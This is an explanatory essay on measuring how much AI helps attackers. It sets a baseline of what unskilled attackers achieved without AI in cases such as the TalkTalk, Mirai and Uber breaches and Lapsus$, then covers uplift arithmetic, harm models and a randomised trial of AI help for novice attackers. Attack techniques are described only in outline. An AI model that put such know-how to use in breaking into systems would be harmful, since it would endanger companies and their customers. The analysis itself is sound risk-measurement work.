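# Judging AI hacking claims against what unskilled attackers already do

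## What unskilled attackers achieve without AI

Unskilled attackers, also known by the older, derogatory term "script kiddies", break into systems with tools that other people wrote and that they could not have written themselves. They were breaking into companies long before they had language models to help, and what they achieve on their own is the natural comparison for any report that an AI system has hacked something. If a teenager with downloaded software could have got into the same target, the hack is mostly evidence that the target was weak and only slight evidence of what the AI can do. The baseline is what a stated kind of attacker achieves against a stated kind of target without the AI system in question. Uplift is the difference the AI makes relative to that baseline, so it means little until the baseline is set.

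In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security writer Bruce Schneier retells the episode in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, and considers the boast part truth and part bravado. Either way, the seven were dangerous because they understood the machines. Script kiddies, who used hacking tools written by others, did not need that understanding. Schneier argues that once such tools had spread, people could carry out attacks without the skill to devise them, and the number of potential attackers rose. That number has kept rising as the tools have become better and easier to find.

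Ready-made tools include scanners, which search large numbers of machines for known weaknesses; published exploit code; lists of leaked passwords; phishing kits with the fake login page already built; and malware for rent. Much of this is cheap. Fortune (2015) described sellers on a dark-web market who offered what they said were live Uber customer logins, some for as little as $1 each. Motherboard reported on a forum thread advertising an add-on that adapted an account-cracking program to one website, so the buyer didn't need to understand the program or the site.

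A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses it. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally publishes a patch, a correction that each owner of the software has to install. The flaw is then a known vulnerability. Attackers can read about it, and somebody often posts a working exploit, so owners who have not installed the patch are exposed to people who could never have found the flaw themselves. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. Unskilled attackers rarely use zero-days, because finding one usually takes expertise and buying one takes money.

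Many break-ins involve no software flaw. In phishing, the attacker tricks a person into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, typically with a message made to look as if it comes from a bank, a colleague or the IT department. Attackers get stolen credentials, which are usernames, passwords and access keys, through phishing or from data leaked from other companies. Because people reuse passwords, a list from one site opens accounts on another. In credential stuffing, attackers try such lists in bulk.

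### Four cases from before AI mattered

TalkTalk, a British telephone and broadband company, lost the personal details of 156,959 customers in October 2015, including the bank account details of 15,656 of them. In its first statement, the company called the breach a "significant and sustained cyberattack". The attack used SQL injection, which works when a website passes a visitor's input to its database as if it were a command. Programmers had known for years how to prevent it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined TalkTalk £400,000 in 2016. Its investigators found that the faulty web pages had come with a business TalkTalk bought in 2009, that the company had not installed an available fix for its outdated database software, and that it had missed two similar attacks in the three months before the breach.

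A boy from Norwich, 16 at the time, admitted in court that he had found the flaw with ready-made software, and said he had been showing off to his friends. The flaw was an old and well-documented mistake, and he needed little more than a downloaded program and some free time to find it. He told others about it, and two young men from Tamworth later went to prison for their part in the affair. Prosecutors put the company's losses at £77 million.

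Mirai, which appeared the following year, took more skill to build than to use. It was a botnet, a group of infected devices controlled by one operator, and it ran on webcams, home routers and digital video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. The Justice Department announced in December 2017 that Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, aged 20 and 21, had pleaded guilty to creating it. At its peak, the botnet included hundreds of thousands of devices, and the three men used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Jha also admitted to a separate series of attacks on Rutgers University, some of which took its coursework portal offline for days at a time. A federal court later ordered him to pay $8.6 million in restitution for the Rutgers attacks.

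Mirai's three creators were not clearly unskilled. According to the Justice Department, they looked for undisclosed vulnerabilities as well as known ones. Mirai is relevant to the baseline because Jha posted its source code on a criminal forum in the autumn of 2016, and other criminals have run variants of it ever since. That October, traffic from Mirai devices flooded Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for hours. In 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part in it. Prosecutors said the intended target had been Sony's PlayStation network. If so, the attackers were able to cause widespread disruption but had little control over whom it affected.

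The 2016 breach of Uber is the best documented of the four because it led to two criminal cases and several regulatory ones. Vasile Mereacre of Toronto and Brandon Glover of Florida started without a particular company in mind. Mereacre testified in a 2022 trial, covered by Courthouse News, that they had modelled their hack on others they had read about in online forums. They tried leaked email addresses and passwords on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The technique was already known, as GitHub had warned users in June 2016 of an attacker doing the same thing to a large number of accounts. The pair got into the GitHub accounts of 12 Uber employees who had reused passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*, and found a key to the company's cloud storage in Uber's code.

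Mereacre testified that the two were "struck" that the key worked, since most companies change their keys regularly. The pair took data on 57 million users. Uber had reason to change its keys. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court opinion on Uber's former security chief, recounts that in 2014 a hacker had got into the same storage with the same type of key, found in a similar way. In its 2018 complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Uber had no rule against reusing passwords, did not require a second login check on GitHub, and could have prevented or mitigated its failures through "relatively low-cost measures".

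Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a confidentiality agreement. After this came out, the company agreed to a $148 million settlement with the US states over the attempted cover-up, Computer Weekly reported. The ICO also fined Uber £385,000 for flaws it called avoidable.

All this took some skill, but less than the harm suggests. The two used a custom-built tool to check accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Plead Guilty to Uber and Lynda.com Hacks*. *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*, a 2019 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says they also admitted passing Uber's credentials to a "technically proficient hacker", who picked out the valuable files. In the same announcement, an FBI agent spoke of "the most sophisticated cyber actors in the world", a strange remark to attach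 to a password-reuse case and an example of the inflated descriptions of hackers that predate AI.

Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. Its victims included Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and the login provider Okta. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that examined major incidents, reported in 2023 that Lapsus$ had got in mostly by cheap and well-known means. Its members phished employees, took over their phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message, bought stolen credentials and offered money to insiders. The Board's members were uneasy because these companies had ample security budgets.

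Uber was also breached, for the third time in eight years. Schneier's first impression, in *Massive Data Breach at Uber* on Schneier on Security, was of "a pretty basic phishing attack". But Uber's own account, reproduced in Phoenix Security's *Security Vulnerability of the Week 12/09/22* (2022), was that the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The contractor eventually approved one of the attacker's login requests. An English court later found that Arion Kurtaj, then 18, had carried out this breach and another at the games company Rockstar, which put its recovery costs at $5 million.

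### How break-ins usually begin

Four famous cases may not be typical. The best-known attempt to count breaches is the Data Breach Investigations Report, which the American telecoms company Verizon publishes every year using its own data and that of many contributors. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. That put vulnerabilities ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse fell to 13%, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) separately.

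Verizon's researchers attribute the rise from 20% to 31% mainly to companies falling behind on patching, rather than to cleverer attackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. They consider AI a smaller factor so far but expect its role to grow. The average time to patch rose by almost two weeks. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, a security firm that supplied some of the data, also reports worse rates of repair. If that is right, much of the growth comes from known vulnerabilities that companies left unpatched, which are the ones for which ready-made tools exist.

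Verizon sorts breaches by means of entry, so these percentages do not separate attackers by skill. The 31% includes both zero-days used by intelligence services and year-old flaws used by amateurs. The figures support the claim that simple methods work against many targets, but we can't calculate from them the share of breaches that an unskilled person could have carried out, which would be more useful to know.

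The FBI counts victims' complaints, and many of them involve deception. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Phishing and spoofing, in which the criminal poses as someone else, made up the largest group with 191,561, followed by extortion with 89,129. Reported losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion, and fraud accounted for 85% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Much fraud involves no break-in, because the victim believes a message and sends the money. These losses are therefore a better starting point than hacking for measuring the harm people do online without technical skill.

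### More open targets than attackers

Many targets are open to simple attacks, and part of the reason breaches are not even more common seems to be that attackers have lacked the time or people to exploit them. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) gives an example from the Uber breach. According to Sanabria, Mereacre and Glover paid a programmer for a script that checked which leaked credentials opened private code repositories, and it found more than 100,000 that did. The pair ranked the affected companies by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came first. They used Uber's credentials and just one other set. By Sanabria's figure, the remaining 99.997% of the working credentials went unused.

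That number is somewhat doubtful, because Sanabria is the only source for it and gave it ten years after the event. A login to a code store also leads to a breach only if the store contains something valuable and somebody finds it, so most of the 100,000 may not have led to one.

Sanabria's explanation, that the pair had no time for more before their arrest, also doesn't fit the dates well. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California says the conspiracy ended in January 2017, the month Uber's representatives met Glover at his home in Florida and Mereacre in a Toronto hotel. The charges to which the two pleaded guilty date from October 2019. They may have stopped because they had been found out, not because they ran out of time. The prosecutors also mention extortion demands to "several" companies, which could mean more than two. Still, even if only one login in a hundred led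 to anything worth stealing, about a thousand companies would have been open to two young men who got to only a handful.

Sanabria concludes that an ordinary business has been safe largely because criminals are few relative to potential targets and none has got to it yet.

The number of unskilled attackers matters most where targets are weakest. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay on skill and ability argued that even a vast increase in script kiddies would not matter, because defences that keep out one of them keep out all of them. That is roughly true for a well-defended company, but false for one with an exposed key or a reused password, which is protected only by the scarcity of people trying to break in. Something that added attackers, or let each one work through a longer list of targets, could therefore do a lot of damage without being able to do anything new.

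### The unskilled attacker on a published scale

Because "unskilled" is vague, many researchers who estimate the risk from AI use a scale of operational capacity from RAND, an American research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale as running from OC1, "amateur attempts", to OC5, the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the levels, defines an OC1 operation as no more capable than what one broadly capable person could mount in several days with a budget of up to $1,000, no attack infrastructure prepared in advance and no existing access to the target. This level includes hobbyist hackers, as well as more experienced people who send out the same attack indiscriminately to see whether any succeed.

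The next level, OC2, covers professional opportunists with weeks to spend and about ten times the money. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and the two highest levels consist mainly of states.

RAND defines the levels by people, time, money and preparation more than by knowledge, so an OC1 attacker is not quite the same as a script kiddie. Someone who writes their own tools but spends only a weekend on a target is still at OC1. Some of the cases do not fit a level neatly. The boy who scanned TalkTalk's website is clearly OC1. The Uber pair spent weeks and brought in help, which moves them towards OC2. Mirai's makers were well above OC1, though many of the people who later ran its code were probably at that level. Lapsus$ had several members and offered money to insiders, so it had resources that no lone hobbyist has.

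In these four cases, the harm did not consistently rise with the attacker's skill. A 16-year-old who was showing off helped cause £77 million in losses. The size of a victim's losses is therefore poor evidence of the attacker's skill, and this will also be true when the attacker is an AI system.

### How well the baseline is known

Nobody knows how often unskilled attackers fail. Companies rarely record failed attempts, because machines connected to the internet receive a constant stream of them, and amateurs do not publish their failures. Verizon's percentages are shares of successful break-ins, so they show which methods worked but not whether an attacker who tries one has a chance of one in ten or one in a million. Any claim that an AI system "succeeds more often than a script kiddie" against real companies therefore has no known success rate to compare against.

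Even successful attacks are undercounted. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that an unknown number of victims never report to the FBI.

The detailed cases have a different bias because they involve people who were caught, and careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones. Uber discovered its breach because Mereacre and Glover contacted the company to ask for money. Court records may therefore make hackers as a group look clumsier than they are. They may also exaggerate how often clumsy hackers succeed, because prosecutors and journalists pursue breaches like Uber's, which exposed 57 million accounts, and ignore the many times someone ran a scanner and found nothing.

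Details can also be unreliable, even after a trial. Sullivan's lawyers say in *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2023) that Glover was 19 when Uber traced him, but prosecutors gave his age as 26 in late 2019, which would have made him about 23 when he was traced.

Young hackers are often skilled, though readers tend to take "teenage" to mean "unskilled". The members of Lapsus$ may have written little code of note, but they were very good at deceiving help desks and employees, a skill that their victims' security teams had underrated. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men aged 21 and 23 whom they suspect of belonging to TeamPCP. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports that the group is accused of the longest run on record of software supply-chain attacks, in which criminals tamper with code that other companies build into their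 products. If the allegations are true, the two men are young but far from unskilled.

The newest statistics are also flawed as a baseline because they no longer describe a world without AI. Verizon's latest figures start in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and some of the attackers in them will have used a chatbot. Older data are less affected by AI use but describe older software and defences. Murray and colleagues needed a no-AI starting point for nine kinds of attack, and they estimated it from threat intelligence, past cases and the judgment of specialists, with one expert reviewing each model. An estimate like this is probably about as good as anyone can do at present for attacks on real companies. A firmer number requires an experiment in which people of known skill attack the same target with and without AI.

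## How to compare an AI result with the baseline

Suppose an experiment finds that unskilled attackers broke into 2% of their targets without AI and 3% with it. The uplift is 1 percentage point as a difference (3% − 2%) and 1.5 as a ratio (3% ÷ 2%), meaning an attempt with AI is one and a half times as likely to work. Both figures are correct, so whoever reports the result can pick the one that sounds better.

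The choice between reporting a ratio and reporting a difference matters most when the baseline is tiny. In an invented example, one in 1,000 attempts on a well-defended bank succeeds without AI, and five succeed with it. At a small shop whose staff reuse passwords, 400 in 1,000 succeed without AI, and 600 succeed with it. AI makes attacks on the bank five times as likely to succeed, which could also be reported as a more alarming-sounding 400% increase, and attacks on the shop only 1.5 times as likely. But for every 1,000 attempts, AI adds four break-ins at the bank and 200 at the shop.

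A ratio with a tiny baseline is also unstable. The single success at the bank could, by luck, have been three or none. With three, the ratio would have been about 1.7, and with none it would have been undefined. Murray and colleagues run into this problem with attacks that do not yet happen, such as script kiddies going after the control systems of a uranium processing plant.

The difference between the two success rates can also mislead. An extra 0.4 percentage points sounds negligible, but over ten million attempts it adds 40,000 break-ins. If a test's targets are so weak that 80% of attempts succeed without AI, even a perfect AI system can't score a ratio above 1.25, so an easy test hides uplift. It is safest to ask for both success rates and the number of attempts behind each.

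### Three claims behind one headline

The claim "AI can now hack companies" may mean that AI helped a beginner do what other people could already do, let an expert do more, or did something no person had done. Each of these meanings needs different evidence and has different consequences.

For the claim about beginners, the right comparison is between beginners with the AI system and similar beginners without it. The attacks are old, so existing defences should still work where owners have installed them. The danger is that more people could carry out these attacks, for example against businesses that were safe mainly because no criminal had yet targeted them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) calls this a broadened attacker base and treats it separately from novelty, which it defines as attacks that were infeasible without AI.

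AI may help an expert without raising their success rate. An expert who could already break into a certain kind of company in two weeks, and with AI does it in two days, succeeds as often as before but can attack several times as many companies. The useful measurements here are hours, money and number of targets.

The baseline for a claim of novelty is everything people have done before, and one well-checked case is enough to establish the claim. But people may have been able to do something even if nobody did it. When an AI system finds a 15-year-old flaw in an obscure program, the flaw may have been very hard to see, or nobody may have looked for it before.

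Reports often use results from experts to make claims about beginners. If a company's own security researchers use a model to find a zero-day, that is evidence of what experts can do with it. A beginner with the same model might not know what to have it examine, or might be unable to tell a real flaw from a false one in its output. Beginners may be able to find a zero-day too, but somebody has to test them to find out.

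AI could also lower the average success rate of attacks while raising the number of break-ins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger levels across AI companies, assumes that AI will lead less skilled people to try attacks that only elite groups attempt today, and that most of these newcomers will fail. For zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations, it puts the newcomers' success rate at 1%, against 20% for existing groups. These numbers are guesses, but the logic is sound, because extra attempts can add break-ins even if most of them fail.

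### Questions to put to a result

Before comparing a reported AI hack with anything, a reader needs answers to seven questions.

- Which attacker? This means the skill, time and money of the people involved, whether or not they wrote the tools. "A hacker using AI" could be the boy who scanned TalkTalk's website or a professional with ten years' experience.
- Which tools did each side have? If the AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on its own results) had a scanner and a library of published exploits, the fair comparison is a person with the same scanner and library. Otherwise some of the credit belongs to the scanner.
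- Which target? A known vulnerability on a machine that nobody is watching is a very different matter from a patched network with defenders on duty.
- How much human help? Somebody may have chosen the target, supplied a password, restarted the agent when it got stuck or thrown out its false leads. Any of these can be the hard part.
- How many failures? Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, as Anterola and colleagues point out. A success with no count of attempts gives no rate at all.
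- What did it cost? The bill should include the failed runs. A break-in that takes $50,000 of computing is beyond a hobbyist, and a criminal with that much money could have hired somebody.
- Is the baseline an attacker of 2022, or one who already has last year's AI tools?

People most often leave out the last question, but the baseline has changed since early 2022 and will keep changing. Back then, an unskilled attacker had scanners, leaked passwords and phishing kits. Today the same person also has several years' worth of chatbots and agents, including models that anyone can download and no company can withdraw.

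Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. Comparing with 2022 gives the total effect of AI so far, which a hospital needs to know when planning its defences. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what the model adds to the tools already available. The 2022 baseline credits a new model with everything its predecessors could do, while a series of releases can each look harmless against last year's baseline and still add up to a large effect. If four models in a row each made attempts 1.3 times as likely to succeed, no single release would cause much alarm, but attempts would end up almost 2.9 times as likely to succeed.

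Like Verizon's recent figures, Murray and colleagues' no-AI baseline probably includes a little help from AI. They assume that any AI in it is too weak to solve even the easiest of the hacking challenges they use to measure ability, and note that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the challenges in one collection. But even a model that solves that many gives a beginner some help.

### Ability is only part of risk

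Many tests of AI hacking use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which solving the task reveals a hidden string that proves success. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at the technology company Cisco, argue that no such test can show how much risk a model poses. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the results will be. Testing a model's ability identifies a hazard and helps with part of the frequency estimate. It doesn't show whether criminals will want to use the ability or how much damage they would do with it.

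By one account, criminals are likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, demands little skill or gets past defences. AI-written phishing emails seem to do all of this. Yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free web addresses could reduce phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails probably hadn't been limiting it.

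Researchers who tested how convincingly a model writes scam emails may have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If he is right, a model that writes more convincing emails could reduce a scammer's earnings.

They also give an older precedent, the large field of research on images altered to fool image-recognition software. A 2013 paper helped start the field, and more than 7,700 of the works citing it deal with that subject, but they found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the technique to do harm. They also put 100 realistic technical questions to AI assistants, which usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate.

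The phishing evidence is weaker than the general argument. Attack counts don't measure how many people each message fooled or how much they lost, and the figures stop soon after the tools appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention slow adoption as another possible explanation for the lack of a surge. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that AI made no difference to phishing, but a researcher with only the models' writing scores would have predicted a surge that did not appear in the counts.

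### The four factors

One way to include what ability tests omit is to break the yearly harm from a type of attack into parts:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues use this model, and an invented example shows how it behaves. None of the numbers in the table describes real attackers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
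| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Break-ins | 200 | 1,800 | 9 |
| Average harm per break-in | $5,000 | $3,000 | 0.6 |
| Total harm | $1 million | $5.4 million | 5.4 |

Break-ins rise ninefold because there are six times as many attempts and each is 1.5 times as likely to work. Total harm rises less than the number of break-ins because the average victim loses less, as might happen if the extra attackers went after smaller businesses. An experiment that gave every participant one target would measure only the change in success rate, as a ratio of 1.5 or a difference of one percentage point, and not the other changes in the table.

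Murray and colleagues call the ratio of success rates "efficacy uplift" and the ratio of total attempts "volume uplift", so the example has an efficacy uplift of 1.5 and a volume uplift of 6. They use "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims than before, and offer no simple formula for it.

They also divide the credit among the factors by taking logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the sum of all the logarithms, with minus signs ignored in the sum. In the invented example, the share is about 51% for attempts per attacker, 15% each for the number of attackers and the chance of success, and −19% for harm per success, which lowered the total.

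### Filling in the model

Murray and colleagues apply this model to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They set out one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. These groups are professionals, far more capable than unskilled attackers, but the calculation shows what a baseline consists of.

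The estimate starts with roughly 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assumes that about 200 of them are ten-person groups. Narrowing these to groups that attack companies of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in by exploiting a vulnerability leaves ten. The estimate uses 200 attempts per group per year, a figure chosen after three calculations gave 150 based on the hours of work an attack takes, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated.

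An attack has to get through nine stages, each with a probability of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If AI made every stage a tenth more likely to work, that chance would more than double, to about 15%, but a test of any single stage would show a gain too small to worry about.

Each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in harm. The ransom makes up only a fifth of this because of the assumption that 70% of victims refuse to pay. The rest is the cost of recovery, which depends heavily on the victim's backups. The total harm is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

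The arithmetic is clear, but the inputs are uncertain. There could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40 groups and from 75 to 500 attempts. The researchers helpfully show where each number came from, so a reader who thinks 200 attempts is too many can put in 100 and halve the answer.

To estimate the effect of AI, they asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine did. The nine estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve certain hacking challenges, discussed their reasons, and then revised their numbers. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. The process took so much work that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five imaginary experts.

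The best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers personalise emails and research victims. This conflicts with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reading of the phishing figures, though a simulated expert's opinion is not strong evidence against a count of real attacks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single one of the four factors accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios.

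Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled teams, but part of the fall looks like an artefact. Their ranges were often narrower than the baseline's and left out the rare, very costly outcomes that had raised the baseline's average.

These results are best read as a demonstration of the method, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the one scenario where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the humans expected far larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' range for that scenario, with the AI of the time, was also wide, from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers get past all safeguards (the training, filters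 and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with attacks) and that defenders make no new use of AI. Their model has aged quickly, too. In October 2025, the best score on the CTF collection it relies on was around 55%. By July 2026, models scored about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues were rejecting the collection as too easy.

### An estimate for low-skill intrusion

Anterola and colleagues fill in a similar model for attackers much closer to script kiddies. In their category of commodity malware and low-skill intrusion, attackers make 20 million attempts a year worldwide, 10% of them succeed, and each success causes the victim $20,000 in losses. That gives $40 billion in harm a year without AI. They then suppose that the public has access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Attackers make 15% more attempts, or three million,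 and 12% of these succeed. The extra harm is 3 million × 12% × $20,000 = $7.2 billion a year.

Most of this harm comes from the number of extra attempts. Even if they succeeded only as often as the old ones, they would cause $6 billion of harm. The calculation also leaves out any use of the new model by the attackers behind the original 20 million attempts. If they used it too, and their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, that would add another $8 billion of harm, more than doubling the estimate.

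The researchers acknowledge that every input is their own guess. They started with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, divided it among ten kinds of attack, and chose numbers that would add up to the total. The $40 billion is therefore the share they assigned to low-skill intrusion, and no one counted the 20 million attempts. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, with everything else unchanged, the $7.2 billion could be anywhere from $1.4 billion to $14.4 billion. The $500 billion also includes spending on defence, which companies pay whether or not anyone breaks in, so it doesn't fit well in a formula based on harm per successful attack.

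The assumptions about access make an even bigger difference. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. For low-skill attackers, the multiplier is 2 if anyone can download the model, 0.6 if the developer adds safety filters to a public service, and 0.001 if only vetted customers can use it. By this calculation, the same model causes $14.4 billion, $4.3 billion or $7.2 million of extra harm, respectively. It is reasonable to think that a hobbyist would rarely pass an identity check, but nobody has measured how rarely, and the 0.001 has no source.

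Across all ten kinds of attack, their total for a publicly available model is $67.9 billion a year, almost three-quarters of it from the two least skilled of their five tiers of attacker. They are confident only that the total exceeds $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's law on frontier AI, though the law applies that figure to a single incident. Their main check is to vary the $500 billion, and the conclusion still holds. But they do not vary the 15% or the equivalent guesses for the other kinds of attack, which make up the uplift. Their main estimate also assumes that AI does not help defenders. Cutting the harm from the two lowest tiers by three-quarters to allow for better defence would reduce the total to about $31 billion.

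Even so, for unskilled attackers, the number of extra attempts and the ease of getting the model matter more than a couple of percentage points on the success rate. These are also the inputs with the least evidence.

### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and several have published thresholds for doing so. If each threshold specified an attacker, a baseline and an amount of uplift, outsiders could check whether a model had crossed it.

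| Developer and date of wording | Attacker named | Baseline | Amount of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | None | None | None; describes what the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | None | None | None; describes what the model can do |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | None | No generative AI | "Sufficient", with no number |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Moderately skilled | Public research and existing tools | "Material", with no number |
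| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – | – |

OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". At the Critical level, the model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Both levels describe ability, so a model can reach them whether or not any particular attacker gains from it. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to "novice" actors and compares them with people who have the tools available in 2021. The cyber levels don't specify a type of attacker or a date for the baseline.

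A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is similar to the four-factor model, but the threshold has no figure for "severe". Of the four companies' policies, only Amazon's describes the attacker, as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. That is a good deal more than a script kiddie knows. The policy covers whether the model would let such a person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

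Anthropic once listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible concern, while admitting that the exact threshold was unclear. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy without settling the threshold. They show the effect with two models from April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it. This is a fair criticism of the policy, though Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.

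OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. The announcement explains that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them "with the right tools and access". This is a serious claim about the model's ability, but how much Astra would help an unskilled person depends on whether they could get the access and would know how to use the tools.

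Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could test. Their lowest level would apply once a model completes an entire attack on a standard simulated network, within a fixed computing budget and a number of trials set in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success in any number of trials meets that requirement, so it doesn't protect against luck. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, say, would fix this, but they prefer zero because they would have to justify any other figure. Their minimum would still be easier to check than "material" or "sufficient" uplift. However, it measures only what a model can do on its own, so it wouldn't show how much the model helps a beginner.

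## The RAND trial with 157 people and its repeat with AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run an experiment on how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment, a randomised trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Hardly anyone finished the harder tasks, with or without AI. RAND published this in May 2026. Four weeks later, it reported that an AI agent had solved all the same tasks, each in less than an hour.

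The first report doesn't quite show that AI barely helps beginners, nor does the second quite show that beginners can now do what took real expertise a year earlier, though someone who read only one of them might draw that conclusion.

### The trial

RAND randomly chose half of the participants to get AI tools and put the other half in control groups without them. Random assignment made it unlikely that keen AI users would all end up on one side, so any difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the AI. RAND also sorted participants into skill tiers and reported separate results for novices and for "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

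The participants were all stand-ins for attackers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on similar studies. The researchers explained that they use students or professionals because they cannot recruit the people they want to study. A volunteer loses nothing by giving up after a frustrating morning, whereas a criminal who expects a ransom might carry on for weeks but also has to worry about getting caught.

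The participants had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges that covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged these as three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a whole operation. The AI group used leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, getting advice or code from them and doing the rest themselves.

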